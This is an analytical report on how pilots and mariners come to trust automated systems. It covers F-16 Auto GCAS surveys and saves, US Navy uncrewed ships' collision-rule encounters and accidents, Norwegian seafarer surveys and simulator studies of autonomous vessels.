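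A successful recovery normally leaves nothing for other pilots to see, because the aircraft flies home. The recording showed them one on the same display they used themselves, so they could see both that the system worked and how it worked, which Lee and See treat as separate grounds for trust. It may also have weakened the idea that only poor pilots need the system, since good pilots can pass out too. But one dramatic success doesn't show how often the system activates needlessly or fails to activate, so the video could have raised trust beyond what was justified just as easily as it corrected distrust.

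Pilots got some direct experience in training by practising with the pilot-activated recovery system (PARS), which performs a recovery similar to that of Auto GCAS when the pilot presses a button. Jedick's *Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* describes a demonstration that began upside down at about 20,000 feet. The pilot entered a 30-degree dive and pressed the button, and the computer immediately took command. This let pilots learn what a recovery feels like while well above the ground. Auto GCAS also became part of the pilot curriculum.

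Finally, the researchers passed what they learned to engineers and gave activation data to others responsible for the system. Until then, little was known about activations outside flight tests. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that a test squadron was working on fixes for problems found in the field. Pilots in the later surveys may therefore have been judging a better system than those in the first survey.

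### How far the evidence goes

If the percentages refer to the pilots surveyed, about 14 reported an activation in the first year, 20 in the second and 26 in the third. The rise from 10 percent of 142 to 34 percent of 77 is about four standard errors, which chance would very rarely produce in random samples. But the share of pilots who have ever experienced an activation would grow with time in service even if their trust did not change.

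The increase in trust is harder to judge. Lyons describes it in words and gives no scores. The yearly samples differ, and the results do not separate pilots who took part repeatedly from those who were new. Participation also fell each year. If half of all pilots trusted the system and were twice as likely as the rest to answer a survey, two-thirds of the answers would be favourable without anyone having changed their mind. Selection of this kind could exaggerate the trend but is unlikely to explain all of it, because sceptics would have had to disappear almost completely from 103 interviews as well as from the survey.

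The study had no control group of F-16 pilots who flew without the chevrons, never saw the video or had no PARS training. The laboratory also sampled 70 F-22 pilots, but Lyons reports only the F-16 results. ASASI lists "extensive interviews and surveys" of pilots among the things that fostered trust, so the study may have partly measured its own effect.

Pilots already liked the chevrons in the first year, when trust was still moderate at best, so the chevrons were not enough by themselves. More saves, the video, PARS training and greater knowledge of the system all came between the first year and the second. Any of these could have raised trust, and they could have strengthened one another, for example if the training helped pilots understand the video. The researchers emphasized the video because pilots said it had persuaded them, but people tend to remember a vivid story better than a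 gradual improvement in software. An experiment could separate causes that the field study could not. Koltai and colleagues proposed one in a simulator, where only some pilots would see the chevrons, to find out whether those pilots flew lower.

Richardson's dissertation, *Applications of the Technology Acceptance Model* (2017), used survey answers from 142 F-16 pilots, collected shortly after Auto GCAS was introduced, to model statistically how useful they found the system, how easy they found it to use and how they used it. It concluded that this standard model of technology acceptance suits highly automated fighter systems. Because the answers came from only one period, the study cannot explain why trust later rose.

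Most of the activations that pilots experienced were not confirmed saves. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, still listed only four saves, far fewer than the number of pilots who reported activations. Some of the other activations may have been false, and in others the pilot may have been about to pull up anyway. Trust rose even though few pilots had needed rescuing, which makes it more plausible that they learned from other pilots' saves.

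The study also covers trust in more detail than reliance. Lyons reports units flying with the system off in the first year, but doesn't give comparable information for later years or say how often pilots overrode the system.

The result also would not transfer easily to an uncrewed aircraft flying alongside. Auto GCAS is part of the pilot's own aircraft and does nothing on most flights. When it does act, it performs one familiar manoeuvre for a few seconds, and it protects the pilot it takes control from. An autonomous wingman acts throughout the flight, can surprise the pilot in many more ways, and may make moves that do not benefit the pilot. The F-16 study is good evidence that pilots can come to accept a machine taking the controls, but the conditions were unusually favourable.

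### Saves and spread

The number of saves has grown well beyond the four of 2016. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and Lockheed Martin counts 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* adds three single-seat F-22s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. Added to Lockheed Martin's count, these bring the total to at least 15 aircraft and 16 pilots, excluding F-35s.

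Each save rests on a judgement that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, yet unconscious pilots do sometimes wake in time. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) describes a Taiwanese F-16 pilot, flying without Auto GCAS, who passed out in December 2025 and fell from 20,000 feet to 6,000 before a wingman's repeated radio calls woke them. But Auto GCAS waits so long to act that a pilot it rescues has almost no time left to wake up and recover unaided. This delay, which prevents nuisance activations, also makes the saves more convincing.

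Lockheed Martin reports that more than 600 US Air Force F-16s have the system. The F-35 began receiving it in 2019, and it is eventually meant to protect more than 3,200 of those jets. The US Navy is about to begin installing it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. On 2 December 2026, Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים* reported that Israel's defence ministry had signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install a system of this kind on its F-16s.

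Early F-16s cannot run Auto GCAS as built because they lack the digital flight controls it needs. Edwards AFB, the US Air Force's flight-test base in California, has worked on digital cards that would let their analogue flight computers run it. Taiwan began seeking the system after a fatal crash in 2018, and lost two more F-16 pilots, in 2020 and 2022, after they passed out in flight. Its F-16s still lacked the system when another crashed into the sea in January 2026. The defence minister then promised to start installation by the end of the year and finish by the end of 2027. A former F-16 instructor cautioned against blaming the January crash on the missing system, because Auto GCAS depends on the aircraft's mission computer and would not have worked if that had failed.

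## US Navy uncrewed ships among crewed ships

Officers on ferries, tankers and fishing boats that meet an uncrewed ship know nothing about its software and have no control over it, unlike a pilot using Auto GCAS, who has trained with the system and can switch it off. The officers can only watch how the ship moves and decide whether to keep clear. The US Navy has sailed uncrewed ships near crewed ones for years, and after a deployment in 2023 it reported how often the uncrewed ships did what people expected.

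### Duties in a crossing

The COLREGs, the international rules for preventing collisions at sea, give two ships different duties when their paths cross. According to Maritime SA, Rule 15 requires a power-driven ship that has the other on its starboard (right-hand) side to keep out of the way and, if it can, avoid crossing ahead. Rule 16 requires this give-way ship to take "early and substantial action". Rule 17 requires the other ship, the stand-on ship, to hold its course and speed. The crossing rule applies only when the ships are in sight of one another, not when they detect each other only by radar in fog.

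Holding course helps because the give-way ship can then plan around a ship moving in a straight line. But the U.S. Coast Guard (1973) explained that the revised rules would let the stand-on officer act somewhat earlier than before, as soon as it becomes apparent that the give-way ship is not taking appropriate action. The officer must act once the ships are so close that the give-way ship can no longer avoid a collision alone. The rules set no distance for either moment, so the officer has to judge what the other ship is about to do.

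OpenJurist's *Part B* gives the US inland version of Rule 8, which requires any change of course or speed to be large enough to be readily noticed from another ship by eye or on radar. The rule also discourages a series of small changes. A good turn therefore moves the ship out of danger and lets the officer on the other ship see that it has given way.

### Time and distance at closest approach

An officer's traditional check is to take repeated compass bearings of the other ship. If the bearing stays the same while the range shrinks, the ships are going to collide. A computer can work from two numbers instead, the time to the closest point of approach (TCPA) and the distance between the ships at that point (DCPA). Let r be the other ship's position relative to one's own, and v its velocity relative to one's own. If both ships hold their course and speed, then:

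TCPA = −(r · v) / |v|²

DCPA = |r + v × TCPA|

To find r · v, multiply the east–west parts of r and v, multiply the north–south parts, and add the two results.

Suppose an uncrewed ship is heading north at 15 knots. A crewed ship, 4 nautical miles east and 4 north of it, is heading west at the same speed. Then r is (4, 4) and v is (−15, −15), so r · v is −120 and |v|² is 450. TCPA is 120/450 of an hour, or 16 minutes, and DCPA is zero, so the ships would collide. The crewed ship is on the uncrewed ship's starboard side, so the uncrewed ship must give way.

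The ships are closing at about 21 knots. For each range at which the uncrewed ship might turn, the table shows how much time is left and how far apart the ships pass if it turns 60 degrees to starboard. The table treats the turn as instantaneous, which makes late turns look safer than they would be.

| Range at the turn (nautical miles) | Time left before collision | Closest approach after the turn (nautical miles) |
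|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 minutes | 1.5 |
| 2 | 5.7 minutes | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.8 minutes | 0.5 |

All three turns prevent the collision. The ships and the water determine whether the last turn is early enough to be lawful, since half a mile may be more than enough room in a harbour approach but alarmingly close in the open ocean.

In this geometry, if only the crewed ship turns, a 60-degree turn to starboard also makes the ships pass at half the range at which the turn begins. To be sure of passing at least a mile away, the officer on the crewed ship therefore has to start turning at two miles. If the uncrewed ship's software is set to turn at one mile, the officer turns nearly three minutes before it would have. Until the uncrewed ship turns, the officer cannot tell by watching it whether it will give way at one mile or has detected nothing.

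The officer's caution can also interfere with the software's plan. If the crewed ship could stop instantly just as the uncrewed one began its turn at one mile, they would pass about a quarter of a mile apart, instead of half a mile if the crewed ship had kept its course and speed. Each action is reasonable on its own, but they conflict because each is based on the assumption that the other ship will carry on as before.

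### The 2023 deployment

In 2023 the Navy sent four uncrewed ships into the Pacific for the exercise Integrated Battle Problem 23.2 and several others. DefenseScoop's *Navy pursuing fixes for robo-ships after observing 'inappropriate' interactions at sea* reports the results that Captain Scot Searles, the programme's manager, presented at a naval conference. The ships had more than 183 encounters in which the COLREGs applied. In over 80 percent, the software did what everyone expected. About half of the rest were "questionable", meaning that the ship's response was lawful and appropriate but not what the Navy would have expected. In another 14, the response was inappropriate.

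If those 14 made up the other half, then about 28 encounters did not go as expected. The ships would then have behaved acceptably in about 92 percent of encounters and predictably in about 85 percent.

Searles treated the lawful surprises as a problem to investigate. He compared them to an uncrewed car that brakes hard on a motorway because it has detected something the driver behind has not. He did not describe the individual cases, but one could arise in the crossing above if the uncrewed ship gave way at three miles by halving its speed instead of turning. The ships would pass nearly a mile apart. But the officer on the crewed ship would see the uncrewed ship's bow still pointing the same way, and its bearing would shift by less than two degrees in the first minute even if its speed dropped at once. The officer could easily conclude that the uncrewed ship was doing nothing, and turn the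 crewed ship.

The figures come from the office that was developing the ships, and Searles did not say who "everyone" was. The people who rated these encounters probably knew the software better than an officer on another ship would, and so could predict more of its moves. He gave no ratings from officers on the ships encountered, though merchant officers' attitudes have been studied separately. However, the Navy deliberately put the uncrewed ships into as many different situations as it could, so the failure rate may have been higher than in ordinary traffic.

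People intervened 157 times during Integrated Battle Problem 23.2. Searles set aside 109 of these interventions as unrelated to autonomy. They involved either problems with command and communications links that someone aboard had to fix, or "matters of human convenience". The other 48 were "interventions of concern". Sensing and perception problems caused 17 of them, manoeuvring decisions caused 9, and hull, machinery or electrical problems caused 11. Weather and other factors accounted for the remaining 11.

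Searles said that interventions of concern occurred once every 42 hours, which implies about 2,000 hours of operation. He added that a person had to intervene about once every four days because of problems with perception and autonomy. The 26 interventions in those two categories would average one every 78 hours, or a little over three days, so he may have counted them differently.

Leaving out 109 of the 157 interventions makes sense for judging the software, but less sense for a destroyer captain who wants to know how much attention an accompanying uncrewed ship will need. With all 157 included, someone had to step in about every 13 hours.

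Panter and Falcone (2022), one a serving naval officer and the other a former one, warned about the machinery of uncrewed warships in *Feedback Loops and Fundamental Flaws in Autonomous Warships*. They pointed to the *Mayflower*, an autonomous research ship. Its sensors and software worked flawlessly on an Atlantic crossing, but it had trouble with its electrical power. A failed metal coupling on the generator had ended an earlier attempt. On a crewed warship, sailors catch many faults early by listening for odd noises and checking the oil. On an uncrewed ship, a cooling fault can shut down the computers that are supposed to report it.

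According to the article, crews have another reason to keep their distance from an uncrewed ship besides its surprising turns. The ship has to send frequent radio reports on its own condition, and an enemy can use them to locate it and any ships nearby. But if it breaks down, a crewed ship must be close enough to repair it, recover it or sink it before someone else captures it.

### Rain, waves and blind spots

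Many of the perception failures began when an uncrewed ship detected objects that were not there. In heavy rain, a wave or a rain cloud can register as a solid object on the ship's sensors. If the software places a stationary object one mile dead ahead of a ship doing 15 knots, the time to closest point of approach (TCPA) is four minutes and the distance at that point (DCPA) is zero, so turning is the correct response to the data it has. An officer watching from another ship sees the vessel swerve in open water for no apparent reason.

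Turning to avoid a false contact, such as a rain cloud, is worse when the uncrewed ship is the stand-on vessel, because it has a duty to hold course while the other ship avoids it. The officer on the give-way ship may already have started a turn to pass behind, and must then start again with less room. False missile tracks on Patriot's screens led crews to fire at friendly aircraft. A false contact at sea usually causes only an unnecessary turn, but officers on other ships can't foresee it because the reason for it exists only in the uncrewed ship's data.

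In one of the 14 inappropriate cases, the errors compounded. Rough seas pushed the ships towards a particular heading, where their sensors picked up more and more false contacts and the software made more and more unnecessary avoiding manoeuvres. Crewed ships steaming in formation rely on other ships to keep their assigned positions, but the uncrewed ships sometimes struggled to get back to theirs, such as inside a box or at a set bearing and distance from another ship.

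In another case, a blocked antenna left a blind spot, and a real ship passed into it. The vessel master, who was responsible for the uncrewed ship, kept track of the other ship, expected it to reappear, and judged that the software reacted too slowly when it did. It is not difficult in principle to keep estimating a hidden ship's position by assuming that it holds its course and speed, and the master was presumably doing something similar in his head.

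The Navy responded by developing two optical systems and using artificial intelligence to separate false contacts from real obstacles. Matching the ships' camera images to their radar detections had also been difficult. A camera helps most when its errors differ from the radar's. That may be the case with spray and sea clutter, but heavy rain degrades both sensors.

### What sailors asked for

Sailors who worked with the Navy's uncrewed ships seem to have worried less about collisions than the programme's critics did. In the summer of 2022 four unmanned surface vessels (USVs), *Sea Hunter*, *Sea Hawk*, *Nomad* and *Ranger*, sailed with destroyers and other crewed warships in Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC), a six-week multinational exercise. According to Breaking Defense's *After RIMPAC, sailor feedback shows evolving view of unmanned vessels*, Brian Fitzpatrick of the Navy's programme office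 said of the sailors, "They're not worried that [the USV is] going to ever run into something." He said they talked about payloads and capabilities, not autonomy.

The Navy wanted to control different types of ship from one console, but *Sea Hunter* and the two ships of the Overlord project, *Nomad* and *Ranger*, came from separate programmes and had separate communications equipment.

This is second-hand evidence from officials with an interest in the ships' success, who gave no survey results or number of sailors. The views they reported came mainly from people operating the ships, who knew the uncrewed ship's orders and could change them. Its behaviour was therefore far more predictable to them than to the crew of a passing tanker. Their lack of concern is compatible with the 2023 figures, in which other people found a fair number of manoeuvres by the same kind of ship odd.

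The request for a common console concerns directability, the ability to change what a machine does, and the exercise showed why sailors might care about it. The operations centre in San Diego was to hand control of an uncrewed ship to a destroyer sailing with it. Officials called off the handover because of a problem on the destroyer, which they would not explain, and San Diego took control back at once. The problem was unrelated to the uncrewed ship's ability to steer itself, but it left the nearest crew unable to command the ship.

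### Two accidents off California

In the summer of 2025 two tests of much smaller boats went wrong within weeks of each other. The first accident happened on 23 June in the Channel Islands Harbor marina, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of the harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

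A Navy spokesperson said a preliminary investigation had found "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", but did not answer when DefenseScoop asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) later attributed the command to a human participant, which the Navy's statement had not done.

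The second accident happened in July, during a test meant to showcase the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. Reuters, which obtained videos of the accident, reports that one boat stalled and that, while officials tried to fix a software glitch, another boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Nobody was aboard either boat. Saronic and BlackSea Technologies had built the boats. From the footage, The Maritime Executive identified the stalled boat as probably a Saronic Corsair and the moving one as probably a BlackSea Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC). It noted that the GARC hit a wave just before the impact and appeared to continue on its course afterwards.

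Reuters attributes both accidents to a mix of software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. Its source for this is one anonymous person with direct knowledge of the matter. The Navy and both builders declined to comment.

Three kinds of fault are easy to confuse here. In an autonomy fault, the software misperceives its surroundings or chooses badly. In a communication fault, a command or status message is lost, garbled or misdirected between machines. In an operator error, a person sends the wrong command or sends a command at the wrong time. The capsizing does not look like an autonomy fault, since a boat under tow has no route to choose. Either a person sent the engine command by mistake or the link between the two sets of software produced it. A switch that isolated the engine during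 towing would probably have protected the captain in either case.

The collision is harder to classify. The first boat stalled because of a software failure, possibly in communication. The second boat's sensors may have missed the stalled boat, or its software may have detected it but failed to steer clear. The second boat may also have been relying on position reports that the stalled boat was no longer sending. It is also possible that a person was steering the second boat, because GARCs can be operated by remote control. Determining the cause would require a record of what the second boat sensed and which commands it received, and the video doesn't include that information.

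The people trying to fix the stalled boat may have had little chance to intervene. If the other boat was travelling at 30 knots, it would have covered the last 500 metres in about half a minute.

### Use after the accidents

The Navy responded to the accidents by ending the June experiment early, holding a safety stand-down and adding safety procedures. Reuters reports that after the July collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, whose autonomy software controlled some of the boats. The Navy's programme office for uncrewed vessels came under review after what Reuters calls a series of setbacks.

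Some of those setbacks were unrelated to the boats. The Navy had already dismissed the office's admiral after the Navy's inspector general substantiated a complaint, and the deputy secretary of defence had questioned whether the office's vessels were worth their cost. At an April 2026 hearing (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026), Senator Rick Scott complained that the Navy had planned the previous year to cut its small-boat effort to nothing, but nobody at the hearing linked that plan to the accidents.

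The Navy's fleet of small uncrewed boats grew from four to hundreds during 2025, the year of both accidents, according to *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026). At the April hearing, Rebecca Gassler, then in charge of buying the Navy's autonomous systems, described contracts under which boats arrived within a week of the order. She told the senators that the obstacle was now the Navy's ability to adopt new technology quickly, rather than engineering. *Robotic Autonomous Systems* (GAO, 2026), by Congress's auditors, likewise named leadership and organisation as the challenges facing the Navy.

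Units have also used the boats in operations and exercises. The Navy began fielding Corsairs, the type apparently struck in the July test, in the Middle East in late March 2026. Military Times' *US Army tests autonomous boats during Philippine exercise* (2026) reports that one of them helped rescue two Army soldiers whose helicopter had gone down off Oman. In the Philippine exercise, autonomous boats from another company escorted a crewed Army supply ship for the last six miles into port, sailing ahead of it and sending back what their sensors detected. ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026) also lists strikes on targets inside Iran. The escort and the rescue are better evidence that crews will work near these boats, because an attack boat does not have to fit into traffic as an escort does.

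The larger ships also moved beyond experiments. Fletcher reports that *Seahawk* and *Sea Hunter*, each nearly 135 feet long, were to deploy under fleet control in 2026, and that the Navy had created a career path for officers who specialise in uncrewed systems. By September *Seahawk* was sailing with the aircraft carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts, the first medium uncrewed ship to deploy with a carrier group. Leidos, which developed the ship's software, says the software follows the COLREGs and steers around designated keep-out zones (Seapower, 2026). Crews can use those zones as firm limits when planning.

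The crews could still steer by hand. A Navy photograph in *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Trains with Unmanned Surface Vessel* (Plummer, 2026) shows a sailor operating *Seahawk* through a local remote control during training with the carrier group in April. The photograph shows only one moment, so it does not indicate how much of the deployment the software handled.

The Navy changed its buying plans after the collision but did not make them more cautious. On 28 July 2025, the same month as the collision, it had invited proposals for a new class, the Modular Attack Surface Craft (NAVSEA, *U.S. Navy Seeks Industry Feedback for Modular Attack Surface Craft Program*, 2025). It cancelled that competition in March 2026 because it wanted ships sooner than another round of prototypes would allow and believed the technology was mature enough, according to Gassler and Trinque's *Maritime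 Unmanned Surface Vessels* (2026). Companies would instead bring finished vessels to a test at sea, and those that passed could receive production orders without a further competition.

In the 2026 test, the Navy assessed how well vessels from seven companies perceived their surroundings, navigated under the COLREGs and completed a long mission. The Vanguard USA's *Navy to buy 30 medium uncrewed surface vessels for $1.2B* reports that the vessels had to run for about 26 hours and more than 360 nautical miles on a single input from a control station. All the companies except Birdon met the terms, although Military Times reports that Birdon completed the testing.

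If interventions of concern still came at random at the 2023 rate, once every 42 hours on average, a ship would complete 26 hours without one slightly more than half of the time, so a single run of this length is only modest evidence of progress. Six successes are stronger evidence, because at the old rate all six would pass on a first attempt only about one time in 40. That calculation does not hold if the companies could try repeatedly. The published results also omit how many ships the vessels met and how many of the vessels' manoeuvres surprised anyone, so they cannot be compared with the 183 encounters.

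On 29 September the Navy ordered 30 vessels at an average of $40 million each, with the first due before the end of fiscal year 2027, according to Military Times' *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs for around $40M* (2026). Galliano Marine Services, Huntington Ingalls Industries and Saronic will build ten each. Christopher Miller, who took over after the Navy fired Gassler in August, said the reasons for choosing them included autonomy performance, design, schedule and cost. Two companies left out of the test are suing over how the Navy picked the entrants. For the next round, Miller dropped the requirements for high speed and refuelling at sea to keep more builders in the competition.

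## Merchant ship officers and autonomous vessels

The US Navy published no ratings from officers on the ships that its uncrewed vessels met. In Norway, where several ferry routes are due to get autonomous ferries, researchers have asked thousands of civilian seafarers what they expect of autonomous ships. Small simulator studies have tested how people steer when they meet an autonomous ship.

### What Norwegian seafarers said

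The Norwegian answers come from a 2023 survey. Reports of it give different sample sizes, mostly because they describe different parts of it. Aalberg's slides on his doctoral research, *Increased autonomy of maritime transport*, put the whole survey at about 7,000 seafarers of all ranks, including 2,016 bridge officers, the captains and mates who navigate. His thesis, *Safety Implications of Maritime Bridge Officers' Trust in Automated and Autonomous Technology* (2026), analyses written comments from 1,009 of those officers. Norwegian SciTech News' *Proud seafarers have strong doubts about the safety of autonomous ships* mentions more than 8,000 bridge officers. That cannot be the number he analysed, because the same article counts 1,789 Norwegians and 227 from other countries, which adds up to 2,016. It may be a rough total for all ranks.

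Respondents rated statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 5 (completely agree). Bridge officers averaged 4.08 on statements about trust in the automation they already had, such as "I can rely on the automated shipboard systems". Seafarers of all ranks averaged 2.19 on statements about trust in increased autonomy, such as "I believe that autonomous (self-driving) vessels will make seafaring safer" and "Increased automation on board will contribute positively to safety".

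The wording accounts for some of this gap. An officer who expects autonomous ships to be exactly as safe as crewed ones might be happy to sail near them but would disagree that they will make seafaring safer. The low score shows that few seafarers expect an improvement, but it is weaker evidence that they expect harm.

Aalberg also measured professional commitment, with statements such as "I am proud to be a seafarer". The average score was 4.67, and about half of the respondents gave the statement about pride the highest score. Among bridge officers, each additional point of commitment was associated with a 21 percent lower score for trust in autonomy. The 21 percent figure is Aalberg's simplified version of the result of a regression that adjusted for age, experience, ship type, trust in existing automation and several other factors.

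Pride explains little of the general scepticism, however. If an officer of average commitment gives autonomy the average score of 2.19, and each extra point of commitment lowers that score by 21 percent, an officer one point less committed would give it about 2.8, still below the neutral 3. Few officers can be much less committed than that, because average commitment is so close to the maximum.

In an analysis published in 2026, Aalberg and his colleague Trond Kongsvik used a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. Norwegian SciTech News' *Here's why seafarers have little confidence in autonomous ships* lists the 12 topics they identified in the officers' comments. Five concern the equipment: the general need for reliable automation under human control, the reliability of the systems themselves, backups, ease of use, and performance in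 different sea and weather conditions. Four concern people: whether they can override the machine, whether they stay on board, whether there are enough of them, and whether they remain skilled and alert. The other three are emergencies, important tasks such as maintenance and evacuation, and a gradual, controlled introduction.

The list does not rank the topics. Many of the comments were about technology, but Aalberg was surprised by how many officers worried most about losing their own skills. Predictability is not a separate topic, but some comments are implicitly about it. One officer did not want to meet an autonomous ship in waves of more than four metres if it failed to take the bad-weather route that crewed ships use. The sample includes only half of the 2,016 officers, and people with strong opinions are more likely to write comments, so the topics may not represent the other half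 as well.

### Why officers trust an autopilot

Aalberg and his colleagues also spent nine days on highly automated Norwegian car ferries and interviewed 31 seafarers. The ferries had auto-crossing, which adjusts course and speed to keep the ferry on a set route. Auto-crossing gives no collision warnings and does not steer around other ships, so an officer has to keep a full watch. Near the dock it sounds an alarm for the officer to take over, and if nobody does, it stops the ferry.

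The crews trusted auto-crossing highly, sometimes too much. Their trust grew gradually with use, and they judged the system by whether it did what they would have done. They also saw it as a tool, and one officer said it freed everyone on the bridge to concentrate on keeping watch. The procedure required crews to take over at any alarm, but in fog some deliberately ignored the alarm so that the ferry would stop and hold its position while they looked around before docking. Aalberg leaves open whether this was skilful improvisation or a drift towards unsafe practice.

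Officers can trust an autopilot and distrust an autonomous ship without contradicting themselves, because they have watched the autopilot work for years and can switch it off. They have neither advantage with somebody else's autonomous ship. The two also differ in purpose, which Lee and See describe as one of the grounds for trust. An autopilot helps the officer, whereas many officers understand autonomy to mean a ship without officers. According to Norwegian SciTech News, newcomers to the industry often promote autonomous ships, which may make seafarers unsure of the motives behind the ships.

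### Informed judgment or defence of a profession

Some evidence suggests that officers are defending their profession. The proudest officers trusted autonomy least, and among them the younger ones trusted it less, perhaps because they had more of their careers left to lose. Ferry crews spoke of the joy of sailing by hand and worried that passengers would wonder what the captain was doing on the bridge. Aalberg argues in the thesis that mistrust of autonomous vessels can come from an unspoken worry that seamanship will be pushed aside. Fear of unemployment may matter less, since the ferry crews showed little sign of it, though the survey did not cover job security.

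Some of the officers' specific objections have proved correct elsewhere. They asked how an autonomous ship would handle a total power failure, and electrical trouble hampered the *Mayflower* on its Atlantic crossing. They complained of unreliable sensors, and the US Navy's uncrewed ships turned away from rain clouds. The officers rate the machines on board their own ships highly, so they are not hostile to machines in general. They know less about autonomous ships because few exist, and Aalberg warns that some of their opinions may rest on rumour.

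Much of the survey is consistent with either interpretation. Trust was lowest on domestic ferries, high-speed craft, small fishing vessels, and work and service vessels. Ferry crews know what it takes to evacuate hundreds of passengers, and their work will also be among the first to change, because Norway's roads authority wants ferries on the Lavik–Oppedal crossing to run with minimal human intervention from autumn 2026.

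A trial could help show whether officers object because of what they know about ships or because they are protecting their profession. If their objections come from knowledge, seeing an autonomous ship cope with a blackout or an evacuation drill should raise their trust, and the proudest officers should change their minds about as much as the others. If they are protecting their profession, the proudest should change their minds least. A survey from a single year cannot test this. Either way, an officer's motive for asking who will evacuate the passengers doesn't affect whether the shipping company has an answer.

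### Encounters in the simulator

An officer might react to what an autonomous ship does, or to being told that it is autonomous. Conceição, Sousa and colleagues (2023), in *Decision-Making While Interacting With Unmanned Vessels*, tested the effect of the label alone. They showed 110 participants six encounters with another vessel on a computer: four crossings, one overtaking and one head-on meeting. In each encounter, they randomly described the other vessel as crewed, uncrewed or of unknown control. Participants read the relevant collision rule and the expected manoeuvre just beforehand, so differences in their knowledge of the rules should have mattered little. They then chose when to act and how to change course and speed.

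Participants were mildly confident in autonomous ships, averaging 3.2 out of 5, and the researchers found no evidence that this confidence affected how participants avoided the other vessel. The vessel's label did seem to affect how they avoided it, but the difference was statistically significant in only a few cases. Another 33 participants steered through similar encounters in a simulator. They tended to pass closer to crewed vessels and to take longer before passing uncrewed or unidentified ones. If the researchers divided the labels evenly, only about 11 people saw each version of an encounter, so a few unusually cautious people could have produced such a difference.

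The participants said they were fairly confident in autonomous ships but gave them more room. They were not typical merchant officers, however, as 73 of the 110 were naval cadets and only five worked in merchant shipping. Those with less training reacted more strongly to the label, so experienced officers might react less.

*Navigator Responses to Safety Challenges in Autonomous Maritime Systems*, by Baldvinsson at UiT The Arctic University of Norway in Tromsø, examines how another vessel's behaviour affects navigators. In a realistic simulator, seven experienced navigators met a vessel that departed from normal practice. Baldvinsson recorded their manoeuvres and eye movements, asked them to rate their workload on a standard questionnaire, and interviewed them afterwards. All seven thought the other vessel was breaking the rules. Most had little trust in it, and they found it harder to keep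 track of the situation. Their manoeuvres also changed between scenarios, which suggests that they were adapting.

Navigators who reported more effort tended to spend less time actively manoeuvring (rank correlation −0.54, p = 0.045). This correlation would not be statistically significant with only seven people, but the p-value fits 14 observations, as if each navigator had contributed two runs. Two runs by the same person are not independent, so the evidence is probably weaker than the p-value implies.

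One navigator called the other vessel by radio, and the outcome seemed to affect how predictable the vessel appeared. Officers often settle a doubtful crossing this way, but with an uncrewed ship it works only if the software or someone ashore can answer. The navigators' distrust may have had little to do with autonomy, since they would probably also have distrusted a crewed ship that steered as oddly.

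### Why a mix of consistent ships is hard to foresee

Software that follows its settings exactly can still surprise an officer who is used to ships with different settings. Weber, Sanchez-Heres and Sjöblom (2023) simulated this in *COLREG 2*, a report for the Swedish maritime research centre Lighthouse, using avoidance software from the marine technology company Wärtsilä. Wärtsilä was still developing the software and meant it only to advise officers, but in most of the tests it steered by itself. The researchers varied its settings for how long before the closest point of approach it acts and for the safety domain, the area around the ship that it tries to keep clear of other vessels.

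In one encounter, the software was set to act 18, 12, 6 or 3 minutes before the closest approach. Although the traffic was the same, the software proposed different kinds of manoeuvre at the later settings, rather than just making the same turn later.

A mix of settings also makes it harder to interpret a ship that has not yet turned. Suppose that one autonomous ship in 20 fails to detect the crewed ship it should avoid, and that the rest turn 12 minutes before the closest approach. If a ship has not turned by then, the officer on the crewed ship knows that something is wrong and has 12 minutes to act. Now suppose that half of the working ships always turn at 12 minutes and half always turn at 6, and that the officer cannot see which setting a ship has. When the 12-minute mark passes without a turn, the chance that the ship has failed is only about one in ten (5 in 52.5). The officer has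 to either wait another six minutes to be certain or turn early, which would usually be unnecessary.

The software on two autonomous ships can also differ on whether an encounter is dangerous. In one simulated crossing, a small container ship was due to pass half a nautical mile ahead of a tanker. The container ship's safety domain reached 0.37 miles ahead of it, and the tanker's reached one mile. The container ship's software at first did not classify the tanker as a danger, then switched back and forth, and finally turned the ship to starboard. The new path cut into the tanker's safety domain, so the tanker also turned to starboard, although it was the stand-on ship. The container ship then turned to port to keep the tanker just outside its own domain.

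The software also did not retain the reason for a turn. After each manoeuvre it treated the new route as its plan and reassessed the traffic. As a result, in one case one ship's software calculated that it had to give way while the other's detected no conflict. Both ships then changed course at about the same time, which triggered further calculations that risked looping.

Weber and colleagues also ran three-ship encounters that human navigators had handled in an earlier project. The human tracks were orderly, even though the COLREGs leave much to judgment, while the software's tracks were erratic at some settings. When the researchers mixed ships running Wärtsilä's software at its default settings with ships running another developer's simpler program, the tracks still looked fairly orderly and much like the human ones.

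The researchers compared these tracks by eye, and no run included both crewed and autonomous ships. The unfinished software may have exaggerated the problem. But the simulated sea was calm and the ships had almost perfect data. In real encounters, false contacts like those the US Navy met could make ships harder to predict.

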